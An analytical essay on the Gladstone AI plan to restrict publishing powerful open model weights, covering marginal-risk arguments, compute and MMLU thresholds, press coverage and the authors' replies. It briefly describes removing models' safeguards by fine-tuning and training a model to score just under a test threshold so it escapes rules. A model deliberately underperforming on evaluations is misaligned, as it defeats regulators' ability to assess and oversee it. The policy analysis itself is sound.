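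The premise about liability gives much weaker support for controls before release. In section 0.5.4.1 the authors describe a gap in existing law but also ask Congress to close it by letting victims sue. Developers would then have a financial reason to be careful even without a ban, though it would be weakest for disasters too large for any of them to pay for.

### The marginal-risk objection

Someone could accept nearly all of these premises and still oppose restrictions on open weights. The best-known case for this view is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), published within weeks of the plan. They argue that regulators should measure a model's marginal risk rather than its danger in the abstract. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing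 tools. A chatbot that explains a dangerous technique adds very little risk if a library book explains it just as well.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst should identify the threat, work out how large it already is without open models, and look at existing defences. The analyst should then look for evidence that open models add to the threat, judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When the researchers applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, including work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found that the research was not good enough to show how much risk open models added.

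This is a serious problem for the plan, because the ease of removing a safeguard matters only if the model can do something dangerous that people could not already do. The authors showed that removal was cheap, but they did not measure what an attacker would gain. The later studies mostly favour the critics. Hong and colleagues gave their control group internet access, the kind of baseline that Kapoor and colleagues wanted, and found no significant difference between the groups in completing the core sequence. Wallace and colleagues found that another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss on most biology tests.

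The marginal-risk approach also requires anyone proposing a restriction to account for what would be lost. Kapoor and colleagues say open models speed up research, besides making inspection easier and increasing competition. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, published their filtered models so that other researchers could study why the missing knowledge was so hard to put back. IAPS's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which introduces a paper led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists similar benefits but warns that the potential for misuse is growing. NTIA also found a wide range of benefits. Open models can also help with defence, because a security team can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company.

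Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that being able to experiment with open models had definite benefits for safety and security, but he thought the risks would come to outweigh those benefits as models became more powerful.

The best reply to the critics is that studies of the models of 2024 and 2025 reveal little about the risk from much stronger ones. A developer that relied on such studies to publish a stronger model could not recall the weights if the model proved dangerous. If regulators waited for clear evidence of added risk, that evidence might come from an attack.

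Another difficulty is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more capable than the best one already available. Each could truthfully claim to have added very little, but the last model would be over 60% more capable than the one they started from. Wallace and colleagues, whose case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on marginal risk, make the same point. They urge developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps does not take open models to a dangerous level.

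Regulators could address much of this objection and still consider marginal risk. They could require a new assessment, including worst-case testing, for every major release, and set an absolute limit that no open model may cross, however little risk it adds. The 2025 studies support such a rule much more strongly than they support a ban on publishing models of that generation.

The two sides would still disagree about the burden of proof. Edouard Harris wanted controls from the start, while Kapoor and colleagues, like NTIA later, wanted evidence of added risk before the government restricted anything. Since no test can prove that a model is safe, a strict version of Harris's approach would keep the weights of every very capable model private indefinitely. The critics' approach would let developers publish some models that later turned out to be dangerous. That risk is reasonable for a model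 that can do little more than those already available, but much harder to defend once a closed model of similar ability has given beginners real help with a weapon.

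## How the compute and capability thresholds work

Harris and colleagues offered the numbers in their licensing scheme only as examples, a point they had to repeat after publication. They wanted to show how an agency could derive a consistent set of limits, and left regulators to set the real ones. The examples are still the best indication of how capable a model would have to be before publishing its weights became illegal.

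### From a breakout timeline to a limit

Harris and colleagues start the calculation with the AI breakout timeline, which they define as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. Nuclear arms-control experts use a similar term for the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted that time to be at least a year, so they limited the number of centrifuges, which correspond to chips in the AI case.

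The plan's worked example uses a target breakout timeline of 18 months to train a GPT-4 equivalent under worst-case assumptions, presumably meaning an actor with good chips, skilled staff and efficient methods. This target depends on how much warning officials need to carry out their contingency plans. The agency could loosen the limits if officials needed only six months, but would have to tighten them if they needed three years.

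The basic sum is simple:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

The outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for large training runs in 2024, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format most developers used. In practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, one H100 would do roughly 1.9 × 10^22 operations in 18 months, or about 47 million seconds. Matching GPT-4's training compute in that time would take about 1,100 chips.

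On these assumptions, to guarantee 18 months' warning, the government would have to ensure that nobody could use 1,100 H100s undetected. At around $30,000 each, these chips would have cost about $33 million in 2024, which a government and many companies could afford.

A limit on hardware also implies a rough limit on ordinary training runs. In one month, 1,100 H100s can do about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, so a developer whose runs stay well below that size doesn't need a cluster that large. That figure is close to the point where Harris and colleagues' example rules become strict, although they may have used other assumptions to choose it.

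### The four example tiers

Mowshowitz reproduces the tiers from section 4.1.3.4 of the plan. The last column of this table gives his reading of what the tiers would mean for open weights.

| Tier | Starts at | Main consequence | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No minimum | Lightest treatment | Allowed |
| 2 | 10^23 FLOP | Developer must check the model's MMLU score | Unclear |
| 3 | 10^24 FLOP, or 70% on MMLU | Developer must protect the weights | Forbidden |
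| 4 | 10^25 FLOP | Nobody may train the model | Nothing to publish |

Each tier's compute threshold is ten times that of the tier below. Mowshowitz thought the detailed duties for Tiers 2 and 3 were mostly reasonable, if the agency set the thresholds at the right levels. The authors considered Tier 4 models too dangerous to develop for now because of the risk of losing control of them.

MMLU is a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and its designers estimated that specialists would get about 90%. The proposal uses the test score to catch models that are more capable than their training compute suggests.

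A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the run, but only learns the model's test score afterwards. A company could therefore begin a run in Tier 2 and end up with a Tier 3 model that it had no licence to train. The agency would need a rule for this case, such as a period in which the company had to keep the weights private and apply for a licence.

The thresholds could also miss a very efficient model that scores above 70% but was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, because only Tier 2 developers have to check the score.

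### Would the rules have allowed GPT-4?

TIME and Mowshowitz give conflicting accounts of the highest limit. According to TIME, the report suggested that the agency could set the limit on training just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. But the limit Mowshowitz gives, 10^25 FLOP, is less than half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. He places GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in Tier 4, presumes Claude 3 belongs there too, and says Inflection AI's Inflection-2 barely reaches it.

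This conflict is unresolved, but there are several possible explanations. TIME worked from an advance copy that was 37 pages shorter than the document Mowshowitz read, so the numbers may have changed. The authors may have assumed a lower figure for GPT-4, since Edouard Harris (2025) later wrote that the report was "mostly written in 2023". Or TIME may have meant a different limit. In discussing the interim safeguards, Mowshowitz mentions a voluntary pause at 10^26 FLOP, which is above GPT-4. The authors' comment doesn't settle the matter, because they connected TIME's description with Tier 3.

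A company like OpenAI could train another GPT-4 with a licence under TIME's version, but could not train one at all under Mowshowitz's. The difference matters much less for open weights, because developers would have to stop publishing them at Tier 3, well below either figure.

### Three open models

Anyone can estimate the training compute of a typical language model by multiplying three numbers:

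compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total. Here are the results for three well-known open-weight models, with figures that their developers published:

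| Model | Released | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Example tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 68.9% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 85.2% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 87.1% | 3 |

Meta's Llama 2 70B scores 1.1 percentage points below the Tier 3 threshold on the test. Someone who downloaded it could probably close that gap with a little fine-tuning, producing a model that nobody would be allowed to publish. Meta would have done nothing wrong, and copies of the original model would already be widely distributed. To prevent this, an agency would have to refuse models that score somewhat below the limit.

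DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. The correct input to the formula is the smaller number. An official who used the total by mistake would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model in Tier 4.

It is harder to settle whether a developer should count failed runs, or the computing power it used to generate training text with another model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that such questions remain open without a standard method. A company that answered them wrongly would only be missing some paperwork under a reporting rule, but under Gladstone's scheme it could have trained an illegal model.

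Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the most awkward case for the example limits. Meta published it four months after the plan came out, and the limits would have forbidden even training it. Other open models have since overtaken it, with no known catastrophe of the kind Gladstone AI feared. This is good evidence that 10^25 FLOP was too low a threshold for a complete prohibition in 2024, though it doesn't prove that the release was a safe decision at the time.

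The limits would also have covered models that people were already using. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in September 2023, after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for that training, which puts the model in Tier 3. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B that December and reported an MMLU score of 70.6%, just over the limit. A rule that took effect in March 2024 could have stopped American companies from releasing similar models but could not have withdrawn these two.

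### Why a fixed limit decays

The calculation of 1,100 chips assumes that a new developer would need as much compute as OpenAI did. But researchers keep finding better designs, cleaner data and more efficient ways to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year.

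At that rate, two years of progress would cut the compute for a GPT-4 equivalent ninefold, to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. About 125 H100s could then train one in 18 months, and all 1,100 could do it in two months. These figures are rough, because Epoch's plausible range for the halving time ran from about five months to fourteen. Across that range, training one in 18 months would take between about 40 and 340 chips after two years of progress, which is still less than a third of the original hardware.

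DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the trend. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, with about a sixth of the estimated compute. DeepSeek said the final training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. About 210 chips could do that work in 18 months, a number far closer to 125 than to 1,100. A newcomer would need more, because the figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

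Smaller models improved too. In April 2024, nine months after Llama 2, Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. It scored 69% on MMLU, about the same as Llama 2 70B, but its training took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, an eleventh as much compute. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini partly on text written by other models, and the total leaves out the compute used to produce that text. Phi-3-mini would have been in Tier 1, so Microsoft would not have had to check its score.

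To keep a GPT-4 equivalent 18 months away, the agency would have to cut its limits by about two-thirds every year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2024 would become 1.1 × 10^23 in 2026. The plan allows such updates, but an agency might not have the political strength to make them, since each cut would bring new companies under the rules and forbid things they had been doing lawfully.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post concluded that regulators should start with much lower limits than current methods seem to require, because governments would probably never reduce them later. He thought a suitable limit might have to exclude GPT-4. If methods improve threefold each year, a limit would have to start 243 times lower, at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, to work as well in five years as 10^26 FLOP does today. That is half the compute used to train Llama 2 70B, so a fixed limit low enough to remain protective in five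 years would be too strict for developers to tolerate now.

A fixed limit can also become too broad. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and gives its provider extra duties. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, they warned that the limit had covered a handful of models when the Act passed but might soon be unfit for its purpose. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more companies cross 10^25 FLOP with models that are far from the most advanced.

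Whether a limit should fall or rise over time depends on its purpose. A limit meant to control a particular dangerous ability, such as giving reliable help with a pathogen, has to fall as developers learn to produce that ability with less compute, while one meant only to help the government watch the most advanced models has to rise with them. Harris and colleagues don't separate these aims clearly. Their definition of a breakout timeline refers to the current state of the art, which keeps advancing, but their example uses GPT-4, a fixed target. A fixed target makes more sense for a ban on publishing weights, because a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

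### Where critics would set the limits

Mowshowitz accepted the tiers in principle but objected to the numbers. He would start Tier 2 at 10^24 FLOP. He would set the threshold for requiring developers to protect their weights no lower than 10^25, and more likely at 10^26, the reporting level in President Biden's executive order. He thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic threshold for banning training altogether, and 10^28 more likely. His thresholds for publishing are 10 to 100 times higher than the proposal's examples, and his thresholds for training are 100 to 1,000 times higher.

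He based this partly on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which he placed a little under halfway through Tier 3. He wrote that a leak of its weights would not be a big deal and would hardly matter a year later. He was more worried about GPT-4, but saw no practical way to stop models of that level from becoming generally available. He objected that banning new models like GPT-4 would either give the existing ones a permanent monopoly or force their owners to withdraw them. He also thought low limits would make an international agreement harder to reach. He still preferred the plan as written to doing nothing, if other countries would join.

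The choice between his two figures for protecting weights would have made a big practical difference. Meta could not have published Llama 3.1 405B under a 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it could have under a 10^26 threshold, which is well above the compute used to train the model. Publishing DeepSeek-V3 would have been lawful under either.

Gladstone's examples are not unusually strict compared with later proposals for international limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals. The four that give numbers would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three of those would also require licensing or monitoring at lower levels, from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP. Even people who want limits disagree by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that nobody has a reliable way to calculate where the danger begins.

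Some of these proposals also limit how fast a group of chips can run, which relates more directly to a breakout timeline. Two would license or monitor clusters above 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second, the peak speed of about 100 or 1,000 H100s. The strictest would start at 16 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 16 chips would need about 105 years to repeat GPT-4's training. But if the compute required kept falling threefold a year, then after four years the same chips could train an equivalent model in about 16 months. Speed limits therefore also become less effective over time, though a very low limit lasts longer.

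### Training less, running more

A legal compute limit would encourage companies to develop training methods that use less compute, which would make the limit less effective sooner. A company allowed to publish only models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would try hard to make a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP as capable as possible.

Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that the training total does not capture well. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a very capable model while staying below a limit. Three of them are fine-tuning a smaller, already trained model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model by adding weights to it. A careful rule could address these three by adding the original model's compute to the total, if the agency could trace where each part came from.

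The remaining method is to spend more compute on inference, which means running the finished model, and it needs no further training. The developer might let the model work through a problem at length, or generate many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* finds that existing rules set their limits by training compute and that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

This is especially important for open weights. A company that runs its own model decides how much computing power each customer may use. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model on a single problem for as long as they like. An agency that approved the release because the model used a modest amount of computing power in training would have measured only part of what the model could do.

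### What a test score adds

These problems all come from using compute as a proxy for danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk and training compute as a "very imperfect" one. You can't tell from training compute how much biology a model knows, let alone whether it can help anyone make a weapon. But compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows it before training begins.

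Gladstone's scheme combines a compute threshold with a capability test, which is reasonable, but MMLU is a poor choice of test. It mostly tests general knowledge, so a 70% score is weak evidence of whether a model can find security flaws or help grow a virus. MMLU also has little room left to measure improvement. Models were scoring in the high 80s by the end of 2024, close to the estimate for specialists, and researchers led by a team at the University of Edinburgh estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A 70% limit separated the best models of 2023 from the rest, but it now covers many small models that run on a laptop.

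A model's tier can also depend on how the developer gives the test. Meta reported two scores for the version of Llama 3.1 8B that it had tuned to follow instructions. The model got 69.4% when it saw five sample questions first, and 73.0% when it could reason step by step before answering. The first score would put it in Tier 2 and the second in Tier 3.

Developers normally want high scores, and critics worry that they train their models on the test questions. A legal limit would give developers a reason to want low scores. Since the questions and answers are public, a company could train its model to answer enough of them wrong to score 69%, and users could restore the missing knowledge with fine-tuning after release. To prevent this kind of gaming, Mowshowitz proposes separating the people who test a model from those who build it, and changing the tests without telling the builders what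 is in them, which isn't possible with a fixed public test.

More recent proposals use compute to select models for closer review, and capability tests to decide which rules apply to them. LawAI (2025), a legal research group, recommended this approach to a California working group on AI policy, calling compute an excellent initial filter and capability tests a particularly promising complement. It also recommended exemptions and several tiers of duties. An error in the compute limit does less harm under this arrangement. If the limit is too low, a harmless model has to undergo some extra tests, whereas in Gladstone's example its developer would lose the right to publish it.

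*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also discusses effective compute, which adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP would count as 3 × 10^24. A limit set this way would stay effective for longer without a new law each year. Agreeing on the adjustment is difficult, because a new method may help a lot with some tasks and very little with others, and companies often keep their best methods secret.

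The US government has since tried a secret capability threshold. A 2026 executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*), set up a voluntary scheme for the government to see some models before release. National security officials are to identify these "covered frontier models" with a classified test of cyber abilities, and the order doesn't publicly define the term, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Such a test measures something closer to an actual danger than MMLU does, and its secrecy makes it harder to game. But developers can't tell in advance whether a model will be covered. That is an inconvenience in a voluntary scheme, but a criminal ban with a secret threshold would probably be too vague to survive in court.

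## How the proposal became "banning open source", and what the authors replied

Many people first heard of the ban through the press, because Gladstone AI put the executive summary online but made readers ask for the full plan. Mowshowitz read the summary first and thought it avoided the hard questions, since its only concrete rule was on chip exports. He requested the full plan, describing himself as media, and in the meantime relied on TIME's report that the stronger proposals were real. Most of the news coverage also relied on TIME.

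### From "consider outlawing" to "banning"

TIME's own article of 11 March 2024 described the proposal in two ways. Near the top, the reporter, Billy Perrigo, wrote that authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models. Further down, he called this a recommendation "to outlaw the open-sourcing of advanced AI model weights". He quoted only single words from this part of the plan, so even the first, more cautious version is his paraphrase. Journalists who relied on his article could not check it against a full sentence from the plan.

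The Decoder ran the bluntest headline, *Banning open source AI models*, with the subheading "Prison for open-source AI?". Fox Business, in *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, kept the proposal's word "consider" in the text but dropped it from a picture caption. DailyAI also kept the word, but said the plan called advanced open-source models "a bad idea". That phrase was DailyAI's own summary.

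| Where | "Consider"? | What the law would forbid | Only powerful models? | Jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, first passage | Yes | Publishing weights | Yes | Possible |
| TIME, later passage | No | Open-sourcing weights | Yes | Not mentioned |
| The Decoder, headline | No | Open-source AI models | No | Not mentioned |
| The Decoder, introduction | No | Publishing open-source models | No | "If necessary" |
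| Fox Business, text | Yes | Publishing how models work | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Fox Business, caption | No | Open-source licensing | Yes | Not mentioned |
| DailyAI | Yes | Releasing weights | Unclear | Yes |

Dropping "consider" was the least serious change. It turned a request to consider a ban into a request for one, but the authors evidently wanted the ban.

Leaving out "powerful" was worse, because a reader of The Decoder's headline could easily think that the authors wanted to ban every downloadable model, including small ones that run on a phone. Under the plan's example tiers, developers could still publish small models freely. The Decoder did mention "advanced" models further down, and unlike TIME, it named a company with a lot to lose, Meta. It expected Meta to publish an open model at the level of GPT-4 with its planned Llama 3, and noted that Yann LeCun, Meta's head of AI, considered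 open source important for making AI safer.

Fox Business changed the target from publishing weights to open-source licences, which TIME had mentioned only as an example of how developers publish weights. A law against those licences would affect a lot of ordinary software. It would also miss some of the best-known open-weight models, such as Llama 2, which Meta released under its own licence with restrictions that open-source licences don't allow. The phrase "how powerful AI models work" is also a poor description of the target, since it fits a research paper better than a file of weights.

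The least accurate version came on 12 March from William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, which makes an open-source platform for building AI systems. In a post on X, he attributed to TIME a prediction that open-source AI "will cause" a disaster on the scale of human extinction. TIME had reported that advanced AI in general could pose such a threat in the worst case. Falcon had combined the headline's warning with the proposal about weights and presented a possible outcome as certain.

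### What the critics argued

Falcon called the claim he attributed to TIME "very silly" and compared the proposal to *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about a state that burns books. The comparison expresses a real concern, since the government would decide which files people may share, including some that are useful for learning and research. But owning a book is a crime in the novel, while the penalties that TIME and Mowshowitz describe are for developers, and neither mentions punishing people who have already downloaded a model.

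Falcon also wrote that closed AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe. He gave no reasons in the post, but there is a good case for this view, because in 2024 the most capable models were closed and outsiders could not examine them. Mowshowitz also expected most of the danger over the next one to five years to come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or from someone who stole their models, though he thought that open weights might become a threat towards the end of that period. This supports regulating closed developers, which the plan would also do, but it doesn't show that publishing their best models would be safe.

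Ben Brooks, then at Stability AI, a company that publishes the weights of its image generators, based his criticism on the document's text. Mowshowitz, who disagreed with him about regulation, praised him for actually reading it. Brooks worked from the four example tiers, and the authors later said that he mistakenly treated their numbers as recommendations in most of his commentary. The mistake was easy to make because the tiers were the only part of the plan that showed a company like his which models it might have to stop publishing. The limits were also low enough to cover Mixtral, which people had been downloading for three months.

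Other critics attacked the evidence. The authors had asked some of their technical contacts how likely AI was to have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and received answers from 4% to 20%. Many people on X ridiculed this as a survey. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to VentureBeat but pointed to a post that he said summed up his view. Someone had replied to that post that a Twitter poll would give more representative data.

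Krietzberg reports in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, an article for the news site TheStreet, that one of the Harris brothers later said "5-10" people had been asked. Harris added that the 20% answer was something of an outlier, but that people working on the most advanced systems had given the higher numbers. With so few answers, we can infer almost nothing from the range about what AI researchers in general believed. The question was also vague. Mowshowitz pointed out that an election result could have global and irreversible effects, and wondered whether it would count if AI had swung the vote.

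The sources' anonymity made the evidence harder to assess, because outsiders could not find out how senior the sources were or whether several of the complaints came from the same lab. Gladstone AI had a good reason to keep them anonymous, since employees who criticise their company's security may lose their jobs.

These objections weaken the plan's claims about urgency and lab security more than its case against open weights. That case relied mainly on how cheaply someone can remove a model's safeguards. Other researchers had already shown this in published work, so the argument does not depend on the interviews.

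Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, criticized the authors' outlook. According to VentureBeat, she pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the paperclip maximizer "a very deep and interesting question". In this thought experiment, an AI system is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole world to do so. She presumably meant that Harris belonged to a circle preoccupied with far-fetched disasters. His interests may explain why he looked for such dangers, but they don't affect whether a published model can be recalled.

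Krietzberg quotes other sceptics who rejected the whole idea of extinction risk, though not all of them were responding to Gladstone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, had said the year before that there was "no science" in it. He wanted governments to deal with the harms that AI was already causing. According to Mowshowitz, the authors answered this type of objection by saying that governments should address both existing harms and extinction risk, in proportion to the threat.

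### Supporters and mixed readings

Krietzberg also quoted people who welcomed the plan. Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said it was "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels", although the State Department had not endorsed the plan. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the non-profit Fairly Trained, thought the plan "extremely important" because it called for the government to act fast. Neither quoted statement mentions open weights, so neither is evidence of support for the ban.

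David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also described real threats. He liked the proposals for securing the AI supply chain and thought the five lines of effort offered several good ways forward. He doubted that human-level general AI was close, and he wanted more attention to bias, deepfakes and disinformation. He didn't want to shut down AI development. He expected the rules to be among the hardest that any government had tried to write.

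TheStreet had reviewed the full report, and Krietzberg's article described four of its five lines of effort, but he didn't mention the proposed ban on publishing weights. A reporter who started from the report could evidently miss the proposal or consider it minor. Reporters who started from TIME's article found it in the fourth paragraph.

Mowshowitz published *On the Gladstone Report* on 21 March, ten days after the plan came out. He agreed with most of the authors' description of the danger but thought it would fail to persuade an informed sceptic. He admired them for making specific proposals and accepted that developers would eventually have to keep the weights of the most capable models private. He objected to the thresholds, which he thought would seriously harm American competitiveness if the government adopted them as written. He wanted people to agree on the structure first and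 then negotiate the numbers.

### How large the reaction was

The traceable reaction consists of some posts on X, about ten news articles and interviews, and one very long review. Several critics were prominent in the industry, but there is no sign that companies organised against the ban or that any member of Congress took it up. Even Mowshowitz's readers, who follow AI policy closely, mostly discussed compute limits and superintelligence in the comments under his post.

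Posts on X are hard to count in retrospect, so the argument there may have been bigger than the surviving articles suggest. A dispute in July 2026 gives some idea of what a large reaction looks like. Companies that feared the US government would restrict Chinese open models signed a joint letter of protest. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Microsoft posted the letter on its website with a longer list of signatories, including OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came under enough pressure to publish an explanation.

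Part of the difference is that many more businesses relied on open models by 2026. Companies also had little reason to organise against a consultant's proposal that no official had endorsed. The proposal was notorious among people who follow AI policy, but it never became a major political fight.

### The authors' replies in 2024

The brothers expected the proposal to be unpopular and had begun defending it before anyone attacked it. In the TIME article, Edouard Harris called open source "generally a wonderful phenomenon" and "massively positive for the world" overall. Jeremie Harris said they loved Silicon Valley's motto, "move fast and break things", but it no longer applied when the possible damage was so great. He argued that one of the worst outcomes would be a catastrophe that shut down AI research for everybody.

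That argument reasonably appeals to the industry's own interests, since a single terrible accident could well bring much harsher rules than a licence. But it also applies to closed models, so it doesn't explain why developers should keep their weights private.

Edouard Harris gave his fullest defence in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, where he presented early controls as a way to keep releasing larger open models safely. In the same article, Jeremie Harris complained that the debate had become polarised since ChatGPT, with big technology companies spending heavily to lobby for light regulation and others demanding "an unrealistic full stop on AI progress". He placed Gladstone between the two groups. Taken literally, however, the example tiers put the firm much closer to the second group, because the top tier ruled out training new models on the scale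 of GPT-4.

He made a similar argument to GZERO Media after publication. He said the question was how to introduce "common-sense safeguards" that AI researchers themselves often called for, not how to stop AI development. He thought many executives and staff at the leading labs wanted a more balanced approach, which gave the government an opportunity to act. He also hoped controls built into chips and software would allow narrow rules with very little burden on industry. The published interview did not mention open weights.

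Edouard Harris used the phrase "common sense" when discussing controls on open models with VentureBeat, and Beall called for "common sense safeguards" on X in January. The phrase could equally describe a duty to report large training runs or a prison sentence for publishing a model, so it did little to reassure people who publish models.

Beall, by now speaking for his super PAC, told VentureBeat that Gladstone had done "a great service with its academic paper" but that the real work was only beginning. He wanted Congress to pass a first law that would move the country towards a flexible, long-term approach, and he planned a campaign to educate voters. He did not mention open weights in those remarks.

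The authors replied to Mowshowitz under the copy of his review on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. They thanked him and made one correction, that all the numerical thresholds in the plan were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", because the field was changing so quickly that any specific number might be out of date within months. They added that the plan contained several disclaimers saying so, and that TIME had correctly described its threshold as an example.

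Mowshowitz accepted the correction and was sorry that he and others had missed the point. But he told the authors to repeat the warning wherever someone might see one of the numbers on its own. Even then, he expected people to treat the numbers as a proposal and thought they would be partly right. He thought an author who needs example numbers should choose ones they would use if they had to decide today.

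The authors labeled the numbers as examples, and a critic who treats them as demands has misread the plan. But the authors produced the numbers with their own method and chose the inputs. If a fair illustration of that method puts GPT-4 in the forbidden tier, readers can reasonably conclude that the method is strict. The authors could have avoided much of this dispute by working out two or three sets of limits from different assumptions, so that nobody could mistake one of them for the proposal.

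Given the correction, nobody should claim that Gladstone wanted to outlaw publishing any model that scores 70% on a particular test. But the proposal still includes a licensing system, a duty to protect weights above some threshold, and a recommendation to consider a ban. If an agency adopted Mowshowitz's much higher limits, the rules would cover fewer models, but a company that published a covered model would still be breaking the law.

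The authors also did not dispute Mowshowitz's claims that the plan's liability rules amounted to a ban on open weights and that developers presumably could not publish third-tier models. Apart from the thresholds, they called his summary good and accurate. This doesn't prove that they agreed with every sentence of his long review, but they would probably have told him if he had misunderstood their position on open weights, which was by then the most controversial part of the plan.

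In June 2024 Gladstone released its policy guide for Congress. According to the company's press release, the guide recommended open hearings on licensing and liability that would explicitly address the limits of current tests of AI models. This was a milder request than the plan's, since hearings don't commit Congress to act. Edouard Harris said in the release that he and his brother, as start-up founders, had begun their investigation with "some skepticism" about regulating the leading labs, but that people inside the labs had persuaded them otherwise.

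Three days later The Washington Times (2024) published an interview in which the brothers discussed security at the labs. Jeremie Harris described employees taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work on AI models. Edouard Harris said that American AI technology was "just being stolen on a routine basis". He had heard that one lab's security official was sure China had taken nothing, because no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared in public rankings. This was a poor argument, since a successful thief would have every reason to keep quiet, but the brothers' claim of routine theft also rested on anonymous sources. The State Department called the firm's work "just one of many sources" that the government might consult.

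### Later statements

The brothers' next major report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), examined how the United States could guard against theft and sabotage in a government-backed effort to build AI far more capable than people. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators who inspected a data centre for weaknesses. The executive summary and chapter titles do not mention open weights.

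The ban would still fit their reasoning. Harris and Harris describe the weights of leading models as increasingly important national security assets and want the government to help protect them from foreign spies. A government that accepted this could hardly let a company post the same files online. Their one favourable remark about open source, in a footnote on the small chips that monitor servers, is that open-source software has security advantages because outsiders can inspect it. They were writing about code, which a programmer can read line by line, so the remark doesn't suggest they have changed their minds about weights.

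According to another footnote, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a tour of a lab, urged him to be "more ambitious", and asked the team to recommend that the government nationalise advanced AI research. He was not the only one to suggest it. The authors considered this extreme and chose licensing instead. Much of the industry saw the 2024 plan as radical, but it was more moderate than some people inside the labs had hoped.

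By 2025 the best-known new open models were Chinese. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the new report, host Nathan Labenz asked Jeremie and Edouard Harris why China was giving its models away. Jeremie replied that nobody outside knew what Chinese companies were keeping on their own servers, but he was certain that senior Communist Party officials now approved of the general strategy. He suggested motives including spreading models that avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, hurting American competitors like Meta with cheap alternatives, and winning trust for later systems that might contain backdoors. Edouard suspected that DeepSeek had not been closely tied to the party before the end of 2024.

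The brothers offered little evidence for these motives, and Jeremie Harris presented some of them only as possible explanations. Their concern that the publisher might have hostile intentions also differed from the argument in the 2024 plan, which was that anyone could turn a published model into a weapon, whoever had made it. A ban on American releases would not address the new concern, and neither brother proposed such a ban in reply to Labenz.

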